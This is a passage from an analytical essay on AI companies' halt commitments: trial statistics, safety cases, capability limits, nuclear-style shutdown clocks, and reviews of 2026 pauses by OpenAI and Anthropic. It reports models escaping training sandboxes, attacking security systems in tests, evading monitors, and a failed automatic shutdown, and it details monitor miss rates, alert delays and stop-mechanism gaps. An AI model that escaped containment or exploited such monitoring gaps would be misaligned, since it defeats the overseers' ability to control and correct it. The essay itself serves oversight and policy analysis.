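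A company can also make the calculation misleading by repeating the trials until it gets a clean set. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 5 percent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. If the company reruns the full set after each failed attempt without fixing the model, it has a better than even chance of getting at least one clean set within 14 attempts. A stopping commitment that relies on clean trials should therefore require the company to report every set it ran.

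### Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic used a proof-of-safety rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter protections against theft and against misuse for weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out that earlier models crossed the threshold requiring these safeguards. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, and its policy therefore required the safeguards even without a finding that the model had crossed the threshold. Other developers made similar decisions that year. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

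The decision shows the rule working with tolerable drawbacks. Anthropic had the safeguards ready, so the main drawback was that they might block users' legitimate biology questions. But the decision is weak evidence of what a company would do if its doubts required a halt.

The precaution also left Anthropic without a clear way to settle the question. The company had not specified what evidence would be enough to lift the safeguards. The question was still open in February 2026, so nobody can tell whether the May 2025 decision was a false alarm. Once a company treats a model as dangerous, the model's safety depends on how good the safeguards are. A rule requiring proof that a model is safe does little good if the company can lower the standard for its safeguards, as Anthropic did in May 2025 with its footnote on insiders.

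### OpenAI's half hour for unresolved alerts

The proof-of-safety rule for Claude Opus 4 applied to a finished model. In August 2026, OpenAI applied a similar rule during training. After the security incident that contributed to its two-week pause, the company set up a chain of monitors. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and pass anything suspicious to stronger automated investigators. These examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

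If the system finds that the model has probably broken a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they haven't proved that anything has gone wrong.

The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as those OpenAI calls Sol. Since 7 August it has also covered every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI had previously concentrated on the activities it thought riskiest and had not monitored every run that used tools. It estimated that the monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use to generate their output, though this varied a lot between kinds of work.

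False alerts could put the rule under pressure. If the monitors sent ten false top-priority alerts a day and the teams cleared nine of them in time, OpenAI would needlessly pause some work every day. It could reduce these pauses by investigating faster or by raising the threshold for an alert. Raising the threshold would be easier, and outsiders would not notice because OpenAI has not published it. OpenAI also has not defined what makes a finding conclusive, and the word "expected" is weaker than "required".

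The half hour starts with the alert, which OpenAI aims to send within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting the behaviour, so up to an hour can pass between detection and a pause. A fast agent can do a great deal in that time. If the monitors notice nothing, the model keeps running and nobody has to justify letting it. The AISI sandbox results show that monitors can miss a lot, although OpenAI's system should catch more than AISI's monitor did because it also examines the model's internal activity and written reasoning.

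### Safety cases before training continues

A company can avoid depending on alerts if it must argue for safety before continuing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument starts with a claim, such as that a training run will not cause serious harm, and breaks it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence that someone can check.

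The idea came to AI from other industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and counted training as part of development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI was requiring one review before a model moved from research to use by staff and another before release.

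A safety case shows assumptions that a list of test results can hide. OpenAI relies on monitoring, alignment and security, and these safeguards probably don't fail independently, since a model that can break out of its environment may also be good at avoiding the monitor. If each safeguard failed 1 percent of the time and the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a million times. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw that defeats all three, the combined risk is at least 1 in 1,000. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, so a weakness that its models share could affect several safeguards together. A good safety case would have to explain why this is unlikely.

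The main objection is that no safety case for AI yet comes close to those in aviation or nuclear power. Aviation regulators conventionally want catastrophic failures to happen less than about once per billion flight hours. Testing alone can't show this, because a single aircraft would have to fly for more than 300,000 years without such a failure. Aircraft makers also rely on the measured failure rates of parts, well-understood physics, backup systems and a long record of accidents. AI developers have little of this, because each new model can have abilities that its predecessors lacked and nobody can yet derive its behaviour from its design.

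OpenAI largely accepts the objection. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they may stay less rigorous because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Feakins and colleagues similarly call the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent".

A weak safety case can still be useful if people treat it as weak. Critics can see which assumption to attack, and the company may discover while writing the case that it has no evidence for one of its claims. But the company may also treat the finished document as proof. To prevent this, the rule would have to fix how much risk is acceptable, who judges the argument and what happens if they reject it. OpenAI's guidelines were an early draft, not a full standard, and the UK government has not imposed one either. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI acknowledged that AI progress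 had outpaced several practices for managing risk. It offered to help develop better ones but said it did not seek to mandate requirements.

### Limits that rise with the ability to monitor

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman asked AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

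The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a sensible place to start because much of the other evidence depends on monitoring. If monitors can't tell what a model is doing, its developer will struggle to show that its alignment training worked or that its safeguards hold. The AISI results also make this threshold urgent, because a developer that waits too long may no longer be able to show that its model is safe.

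Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next word fragment. The loss is the average of −ln(probability given to the fragment that actually comes next), and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

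Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had argued for this measure a week earlier. In his view, most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and later training mainly harnesses that intelligence. He published OpenAI's scores even though they would show competitors where the company stood. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

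Perplexity avoids some of the problems with other tests. It has no pass mark that every strong model reaches, so it saturates much more slowly. Developers measure it before the later stages of training, when a model is probably less likely to recognise a test and act differently. If Wang and colleagues are right that the ability to reason silently follows pretraining, perplexity should also give some warning that a model will be harder to monitor.

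But a limit on pretraining doesn't cover what a model gains afterwards, which can be a lot. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December by comparing two OpenAI models, according to The Rupture Brief. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". This seems a serious problem for a limit meant to protect monitoring, since models learn to use tools and chase rewards through reinforcement learning.

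Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a generally favourable commentary, found the same gap over a longer period. By OpenAI's own figures, pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The scores are also hard to compare between companies because they split text into different fragments and train on different data. OpenAI has used its own unpublished code as the test text since GPT-3.5, and Kaplan noted that each company measures itself on a different codebase. Mowshowitz suggested starting with the trend within each company's own models, which needs no common scale, but a limit shared between companies does need one.

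Even with a perfect measure, the companies would not know where to put the limit. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the proposal did not specify the first limit, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if one did not. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the essay, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That criticism is fair to the proposal as it stands, since a company could accept all of it and still not know whether its next model was allowed, but it is too harsh on the principle, because a limit that moves only when someone demonstrates safety can be strict.

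A workable first check would specify a monitoring test and a maximum miss rate. With a test like AISI's, companies could agree not to pass the first threshold until their monitors missed fewer than 1 percent of a model's attempts to escape a sandbox. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take 300 attempts without a miss, or about 830 runs if the model refused to try in 64 percent of runs. Claude Mythos 5.2, which escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of its attempts, would have failed by a wide margin in the weakest sandbox. Its developer could reasonably have asked for a test with stronger protections and a monitor that also reads the model's reasoning, but the developer would then have had to show that the reasoning was still informative.

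## Specifying what halts, who orders it and what allows a restart

A trigger and a rule for unclear tests determine when a company must stop. The halt clause must specify which activity stops, who can order the halt, how fast the order takes effect, what the company will announce, and what must be true before the activity resumes. If the clause leaves any of these open, executives have to decide it during an emergency, when they will be tempted to choose the easiest answer.

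"We will pause development" could mean pausing the pre-training of the next model, RL on the current one, tests in which the model uses tools, or its use by staff. A usable clause names the activity and the models it covers, for example all RL on models at least as capable as a named one. It should also list what may continue, because researchers usually have to run a model to find out what is wrong with it, and a complete halt would keep them from fixing it.

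Stopping a model should require less seniority than restarting it, because a mistaken halt of a few hours does little harm and a mistaken restart may do more. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes only a slow process run by senior people, in which an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. That can work for decisions that take weeks, but if a model is misbehaving in the middle of the night, someone on duty needs to be able to stop it without asking for approval. OpenAI's August 2026 rule, which gives on-call teams half an hour to clear an alert, partly meets this need.

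The speed of a halt depends on how long it takes to give the order after the trigger, and how long the system then takes to stop. Companies tend to publish the second figure, which depends mostly on engineering. The first depends on people and is usually longer.

The announcement should give the start date, the halted activity, the reason and the restart condition, and a second announcement should follow when work resumes. A company may have good reason to withhold details for a while, for example because a security flaw has not been fixed, but it can still disclose that it has stopped.

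Restart conditions are often the vaguest part of a commitment to halt. A company can promise to restart only after a fixed time has passed, after it has finished a piece of work, after it has produced a certain kind of evidence, or after it feels confident. Outsiders can easily check whether the time has passed, and they can check the work or evidence if the company publishes enough about it, but they can't check whether the company feels confident.

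A complete clause can be short. A company might promise that if a model gains unauthorised access to an outside system, anyone on the safety or security rota can stop all RL on models of that class. It would also commit to ending the models' output within a minute of the order and publishing a notice within three days. RL would resume only after an outside tester had failed to reproduce the breach in a set number of attempts. The numbers are invented, but each can be checked.

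### The shutdown clock in a nuclear plant

US nuclear plants have operated under halt clauses of this kind for decades. Each plant's licence includes technical specifications, which list the safety systems that must work while the reactor runs and the steps operators must take when one fails. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes a standard version for each main type of reactor, and the *Standard Technical Specifications* for Westinghouse plants give the deadlines for these steps in hours.

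One required system is the emergency cooling that floods the core with water if a pipe breaks. It has two separate sets of pumps and valves, called trains, and one train is enough to cool the core. If one fails, the operators have 72 hours to repair it. If they can't, they must stop the chain reaction within the next 6 hours and have the reactor partly cooled within the next 12. If the two trains together can no longer deliver the flow of one, the operators get no time for repairs and a stricter shutdown deadline applies immediately.

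| Time since the loss | What the operators must have done |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | Begun the shutdown |
| 7 hours | Stopped the chain reaction (hot standby) |
| 13 hours | Cooled the reactor water below 350°F, or 177°C (hot shutdown) |
| 37 hours | Cooled it to 200°F, or 93°C, or less (cold shutdown) |

All four deadlines count from the same moment, so a slow start leaves less time for the rest. The operators on shift can shut the reactor down without asking management. Once they begin a required shutdown, the plant has four hours to notify the NRC, which posts such notices online. If they repair the system partway through, they may stop the shutdown. Otherwise they generally can't return to power until the system works. A plant that wants more time must ask the NRC, which can agree for a limited period not to enforce a deadline.

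The deadline starts when the plant loses the safeguard, and nobody has to show that an accident is likely. This may be the most useful part for AI, because a developer often can't tell whether its model is dangerous but does know whether its monitors are running. It could promise, for example, that if the monitoring of an RL run fails, its engineers will restore it within a fixed number of hours or halt the run.

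The number of hours can be worked out roughly. Suppose that a model running without its monitor causes a serious incident λ times an hour on average, and the company accepts a risk ε each time the monitor fails. For small risks, the chance of an incident in t hours is about λt, so the longest acceptable outage is

t = ε/λ

If a model causes one serious incident per 1,000 hours and the company accepts a 1 percent risk, the company can run it without the monitor for 10 hours. If a more capable model causes an incident every 100 hours, the limit falls to one hour. A fixed time limit therefore protects less as models become more capable, just as a fixed compute threshold does.

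The nuclear clock depends on data and outside enforcement that AI companies lack. Engineers know how fast an uncooled core heats up and have decades of records on how often pumps fail, whereas an AI company's figure for λ would be a guess. The NRC also approves each plant's specifications and can penalize an operator that violates them. AI companies write their own halt clauses and decide for themselves whether they have complied.

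### The halts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed at least ten halts, delays or waiting periods in 2026, not counting the models that the US government made companies withdraw. Several followed incidents in which AI agents escaped the environments meant to contain them or acted beyond their instructions.

| Halt | Ordered by | What stopped | How fast | When announced | Restart condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
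| Long-running model | OpenAI | Internal use | Not stated | 20 July, weeks after access resumed | None stated in advance |
| Two-week pause | OpenAI | RL on the latest models intended for release | At once for work that could run code or reach the internet | 18 August, afterwards | Stronger security and wider monitoring |
| Largest RL run | OpenAI | One large run | Not stated | 18 August, during the hold | More evidence of alignment |
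| Astra | OpenAI | Internal work that did not meet new security controls | Within about a day | 7 August | Meeting the controls |
| Summer training pause | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Not stated | About 1 September | None reported |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Manual stop of the run concerned after about two and a half hours | About 25 September | Validated fixes and further adversarial testing |
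| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Release | Before release | 28 September, after a press report | None stated |
| Next model | Anthropic | Pre-training | Before the start | 30 November, during the delay | Higher standard of alignment and security, not before January 2027 |
| New advanced models | Anthropic | General release | Before release | 30 November | Safety and security keeping up with development |
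| 14-day wait | Anthropic | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | From the start of each model's use | 30 November | 14 days pass |

The companies were best at naming the activity they halted, usually precisely enough to show that other work went on, which a bare promise to pause would have hidden. They were worst at naming who ordered the halt. OpenAI attributes every decision in its July and August posts to "we", so an outsider can't tell whether the safety staff stopped the work over the research staff's objections, or whether the chief executive had to agree.

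Hardly any of these halts fulfilled a commitment the company had already published. The Astra restrictions are the main exception, since OpenAI tied them to its Preparedness Framework. The others look like decisions managers made after a problem appeared or, in Anthropic's case, before one did. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the summer pauses but wanted predictable and verifiable ones, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". An improvised halt can still be a good decision, but a company that halted in August without being bound to has given little evidence of what it would do next time, when it might have more to lose by halting.

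Announcing a halt afterwards also has a drawback, as two of the cases show. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI's account of the long-running model, came out several weeks after staff had regained limited access, so nobody outside the company could ask what would allow a restart while the model was off.

The other case is Anthropic's pause in the training of unreleased models. On 19 August, the day after OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might require such a pause. About two weeks later, Anthropic said that it had paused training for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. Those dates suggest that its pause was probably under way, or had just ended, when the Axios article appeared. Anthropic may have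 been referring to a narrower kind of misbehaviour, and it did later disclose the pause. But for part of August, readers had reason to believe that only OpenAI had needed to pause.

### How OpenAI decided to restore access in July

OpenAI's restart test for the long-running model was fairly thorough, though OpenAI didn't announce it in advance. The model can work on its own for very long periods, and during limited internal use it behaved in ways that the existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI withdrew access and built new evaluations from those incidents. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows each task throughout and can pause it. Then it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place.

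The safeguards caught much more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. In the several weeks before its July post, OpenAI saw no serious evasion of the safeguards.

This is a sensible way to design a restart, because the safeguards have to handle the failures that caused the halt. It gives weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet. The replays were also imperfect, as OpenAI noted. The model might not repeat the misbehaviour, because of randomness and because OpenAI couldn't rebuild each situation exactly. OpenAI also published no pass mark, so the July account doesn't indicate whether access would have stayed off if the safeguards had missed, say, one moderately serious action in fifty.

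### Two restart conditions for the largest August run

OpenAI's August measures had several parts. Right after the July security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any task where they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It soon restored a more limited and secure way of executing code, then reviewed each workload separately. The two-week pause in RL covered the latest models intended for release. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first, so the halt did not block research that might allow a restart.

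The largest planned RL run stayed on hold longer. In its August post, OpenAI said it would first use smaller runs to assess the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Ten days later, on 28 August, it restarted the large run. OpenAI disclosed the restart on 1 September but gave a different reason for it, that the new safety and security requirements were now in place. It didn't say what the smaller runs had shown about alignment.

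OpenAI may well have had the evidence. The same post contains encouraging alignment results for Astra, and the large run was for future versions of that model. But the condition in the first post was evidence about the model's behaviour, and the reason given in the second concerned requirements for the environment around it. A company can meet such requirements by finishing a security upgrade, even if the model's behaviour has not improved. If OpenAI had published a list of conditions in August and ticked them off in September, outsiders could have seen whether it had dropped one.

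### Astra and the promise to halt development

Astra is the best test of a written halt clause so far. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the critical level for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The framework then calls on OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate standards for safeguards and security. The framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, whatever the company's release plans.

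On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra, and it published the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Internal work had to pause unless it met stricter controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted tools and better protection of the weights.

By 18 August some Astra training and evaluations met the new requirements, while a significant number of other workloads were still waiting. OpenAI wrote that it had defined the stronger requirements in the weeks since the July incident and had started to put them in place. It gave no single date for specifying a critical standard. On 28 August it restarted the large RL run for future versions of Astra.

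Four days later OpenAI confirmed that Astra was critical, its first model at that level, and said in the same announcement that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to give a release date. The model was out as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, when Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) described it as already launched.

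Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on when the rule requires a halt. If a halt is required only once OpenAI finds that a model is critical, the company never had to stop, because by 1 September it had specified new requirements and could make the finding and continue. If a halt is required as soon as OpenAI can't rule out the critical level, it should have halted all further development of Astra on 7 August until the standards were ready, but it stopped only part of the work.

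OpenAI has a fair defence even on the stricter reading, because it already had at least an outline of the controls when it announced the restrictions, and it let only activities that met them continue. But eleven days later it still described its requirements as ones it had "defined and started implementing". Outsiders cannot tell whether the August controls were a finished critical standard or a first draft.

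The clause is also easier to satisfy than it sounds. Read literally, it lets development resume once OpenAI has written down adequate standards. A separate passage, on safeguards during development, covers meeting them. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, was stricter because it barred the company from developing a model further if it still scored "critical" with its safeguards counted.

In another respect, the clause goes too far, because much of what made Astra safer was itself further development. OpenAI tested whether models given very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent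 for Sol. If OpenAI had stopped all work on Astra on 7 August, it could not have trained the model further to refuse such requests. A better clause would exempt training that makes a model safer, provided it takes place under the company's strictest security.

So the rule did not work as written, at least if a reader takes "halt further development" literally. It was still useful as a warning, because it gave OpenAI a reason to act before it was certain, to disclose its doubts within a day and to delay parts of the work for weeks. A framework without a critical level might have produced none of this. But the standard for ending the halt was not public when the halt was due, and OpenAI was both writing that standard and judging its own compliance.

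The September announcement didn't supply a measurable standard either. OpenAI said the safeguards had to robustly prevent malicious users from building attacks with Astra, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model took on its own. It published test results but no score below which it would have withheld the model. A refusal rate of 91.5 percent means the model itself let through about one attempt in twelve. OpenAI relies on further layers, including classifiers and monitors, to catch those, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. These may be good reasons for going ahead, but a reader can't tell whether 85 percent would also have been enough.

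### The stop that failed in September

Less than three weeks after that announcement, on 20 September, an internal research model escaped its restricted training environment. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

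Detection was therefore faster than OpenAI's August target of alerting its teams within 30 minutes, but the run went on for about five times the half hour that the August rule allowed. It isn't clear why the person who acknowledged the alert did not stop the run sooner. They may have assumed that the automatic system had already stopped it, which is a common way for backups to fail. A halt clause should therefore require someone to confirm that the activity has ended.

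OpenAI halted training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models. It disclosed the halt about five days later and resumed on 1 October, according to its November account. This halt came closest of any in 2026 to covering the five elements. Its scope was broad and clear, and work would resume once OpenAI had validated its fixes and done more adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved and to start a new run with better alignment instead.

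A second version of the restart condition was looser. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). Outsiders can ask to see the results of adversarial tests, but a condition based on a company's confidence gives them no specific evidence to request. OpenAI published its proposal for safety cases on 28 September, during the pause. Publishing a summary of such a case at each restart would be a simple way for a company to show that it had met its own condition.

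On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, after the Wall Street Journal had reported the delay. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. This is good evidence that the company will withhold a nearly finished product for safety reasons, even at a real loss. But OpenAI did not say where the bar was, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether later models had to meet the same one. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

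### Control Room and the 35 seconds

In November OpenAI described a new central system for stopping models in research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a model's output ends no more than 35 seconds after a decision to intervene. At that speed, the person who acknowledged the September alert could have ended the model's output before the nineteenth minute.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how OpenAI stops a research job. A model in the job produces text only when the job requests output from the computers running the model, and each request now needs authorisation. To stop the job, a person or a monitor sends its identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as ended, and the system refuses its next request. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because part of the system briefly stores recent authorisations. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate.

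Control Room's most important feature is that if it fails, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the system refuses all requests that depend on it until the service is back. Many nuclear reactors use the same principle, with electromagnets holding the control rods above the core so that a power failure drops them in and stops the chain reaction. In September a failed shutdown left the model running. Control Room should prevent a repeat, because the model would stop whenever the stop mechanism failed, so there would be no need for a rule about how long a run may continue without it.

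Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. As described, though, it acts on a model's output. That makes it well suited to stopping RL, in which the model constantly produces attempts at tasks. Pre-training mostly feeds the model existing text and needs no such output, so halting it would probably need another mechanism. Refusing a request also doesn't undo what the model has already done, so a program it started on another computer may keep running.

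The 35 seconds also start only when the order is given, which under OpenAI's August rules can be up to an hour after detection. If the order takes the full hour, eliminating the 35 seconds would shorten the total time from detection by about 1 percent.

Automatic orders to halt help more. OpenAI's monitors can now pause a job directly when the risk is high enough. Over the summer, Anthropic built a similar tool that blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit a test environment, ends the task and then alerts a person. Stopping before asking a person causes more false alarms, but it limits what a fast model can do before someone responds. This works well for single tasks, which are easy to restart. A false alarm is more disruptive in a large training run, and a company may be tempted to make the alarm less sensitive.

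### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Unlike the earlier halts, Anthropic's announcements of 30 November were not a response to an incident. The company had decided that training its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had. It therefore delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the protection of its model weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes chief executive Dario Amodei's explanation.

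This comes closer to the purpose of a stopping commitment than a pause after an accident does. Anthropic compared its safeguards with what the next model would need, found them too weak and waited. Delaying pre-training also acts before there are any weights to steal or any model to contain. But it risks letting competitors get ahead, since Amodei reckons that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

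Outsiders cannot easily confirm the delay, however. A reader of the LessWrong post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pre-training one group of models and moved its computers on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake delay. That is reasonable, but it relies on employees taking a personal risk. Anthropic could settle the question more directly by letting an outside evaluator see its training schedule from before the decision and its computing records for the six weeks.

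The restart condition combines a date with a standard. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported for Axios that the delay would last until at least January. If pre-training begins then, outsiders will know that the six weeks are over, but not whether Anthropic has reached the higher standard. The company could name one or two of the security improvements it was waiting for and ask an outsider to confirm them before the run starts.

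Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had also held back finished models, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. That condition is hard to test because development continues while the safeguards improve.

Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones. This is the most precise of the new measures, and it aims to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model speeds up work on its successor. The wait is still an experiment, and Amodei said it could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

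A fixed two-week wait matters more as development gets faster. Suppose a company takes T days to build each generation of models and can't start on the next one until the newest model is available to help. With the wait, each generation takes T + 14 days.

| Time per generation without the wait | With the wait | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 104 days | 16 percent |
| 28 days | 42 days | 50 percent |
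| 7 days | 21 days | 200 percent |

The 28-day case resembles an example of critical self-improvement in OpenAI's framework, in which a generation of progress takes about four weeks and that pace is sustained for several months. However fast the models became, the wait would hold a company to about 26 generations a year. This would limit the most extreme scenarios without anyone having to measure how much AI is speeding up research.

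In practice the effect would be smaller, because researchers could presumably keep using the previous model during the wait. The company also has to define what counts as a new frontier model. If a modest update to an existing model doesn't count, it could improve its research assistant in many small steps without ever waiting. The wait would also end whether or not anyone had learned anything. To turn it into a safety check, Anthropic would have to specify which tests it runs during the 14 days and keep the model out of capabilities research if it fails one, even on day 13.

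## Reading what a company has promised

Most of the halts of 2026 were not required by any published promise. An outsider who wants to know what a company must do next time has to read the halt clause in its framework and ask which actions by the company would break it. If none would, the clause is not a commitment. What counts as breaking it depends on the clause's verb, its threshold, the stage it covers, who decides, and the exceptions.

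A company that says it "will" halt breaks its promise if it carries on, but one that "intends to" or "aims to" halt can carry on and still have been sincere. "May" only permits a company to do what it could do anyway, so nothing it does can violate the clause. "Expects to" is a forecast, so a company breaks no promise if the forecast turns out wrong. OpenAI made such a forecast in a passage of its 2025 Preparedness Framework quoted by Stelling and colleagues, which said it expected to update the document before any model reached the critical level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after disclosing that it could not rule out that level for Astra, OpenAI was still planning the update. When it confirmed on 1 September that Astra was critical, it linked to its 2025 announcement of the framework.

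A precise threshold can still be too loose. xAI's framework of August 2025 allowed the release of a model that was dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a test of whether models lie. Its other limit was tighter, requiring the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, but that benchmark was internal, so outsiders could not repeat the test. A framework can also omit a danger entirely. The Meta framework that Stelling and colleagues scored did not mention loss of control, so its halt clause would not have covered the kind of escape that led to several of the 2026 halts.

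The stage a promise covers matters because a promise about release doesn't stop a model from escaping during training, as an OpenAI model did in September. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for models with "high" capability, and also during development for those with "critical" capability.

OpenAI's framework gives its leadership all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", although the board can reverse them. The South Korean company Naver leaves the final decision to its board or the board's risk committee. It may be easier for directors to halt a model than for executives who have spent a year preparing it for release.

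Exceptions are the easiest part to miss because they often appear separately from the limits. xAI set its release limits in one place and wrote in another that a model's benefits may outweigh the risks a benchmark identifies. Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor lacks them. The word "or" can also create an exception, as in Google DeepMind's first framework, which let the company halt or adopt additional protocols.

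### A firm clause and a hedged one

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains one of the firmest halt clauses. It applies to the critical level in all three areas the framework tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Until OpenAI has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard", it must "halt further development".

"Halt" is an instruction, with no "may" or "as appropriate" to soften it. "Development" means the clause applies long before a model is released, which few clauses do. "Further" limits the halt to future work and leaves open what happens to a model that customers already use. "Specified" is the weakest word, since OpenAI can satisfy it by writing a standard down, as the Astra case showed. "A Critical standard" has no definition, so OpenAI decides what is good enough when the question arises.

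The clause also depends on when a model counts as critical. For self-improvement, one of the two tests is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustains that pace for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI could build about three generations before that test required a halt. The other test, a research agent better than any human, could be met earlier, but OpenAI has not specified how it would measure this.

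xAI's clause on shutting down a dangerous system is much more hedged. It applies if the company determines that letting a system run would "materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophic event". In that case xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" until it has "developed a more targeted response".

The clause takes effect only if xAI itself makes the determination. "Materially" doesn't specify how large the increase must be. "Unjustifiably" gives xAI more discretion, because it could accept a large increase in the risk of catastrophe if it thought the benefits justified it. "May" means that xAI doesn't have to act even after making the determination. "The relevant system" is the one that is running, so xAI could continue training its successor. xAI can end the shutdown once it has developed a response, even if no one has shown that the response works.

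Replacing "may" with "will" would help less than it seems, because xAI could still decline to make the determination. A firmer version would be triggered by an event others can observe, such as a system gaining unauthorised access to an outside network, and require xAI to test its response before switching the system back on.

### How twelve companies scored on halting

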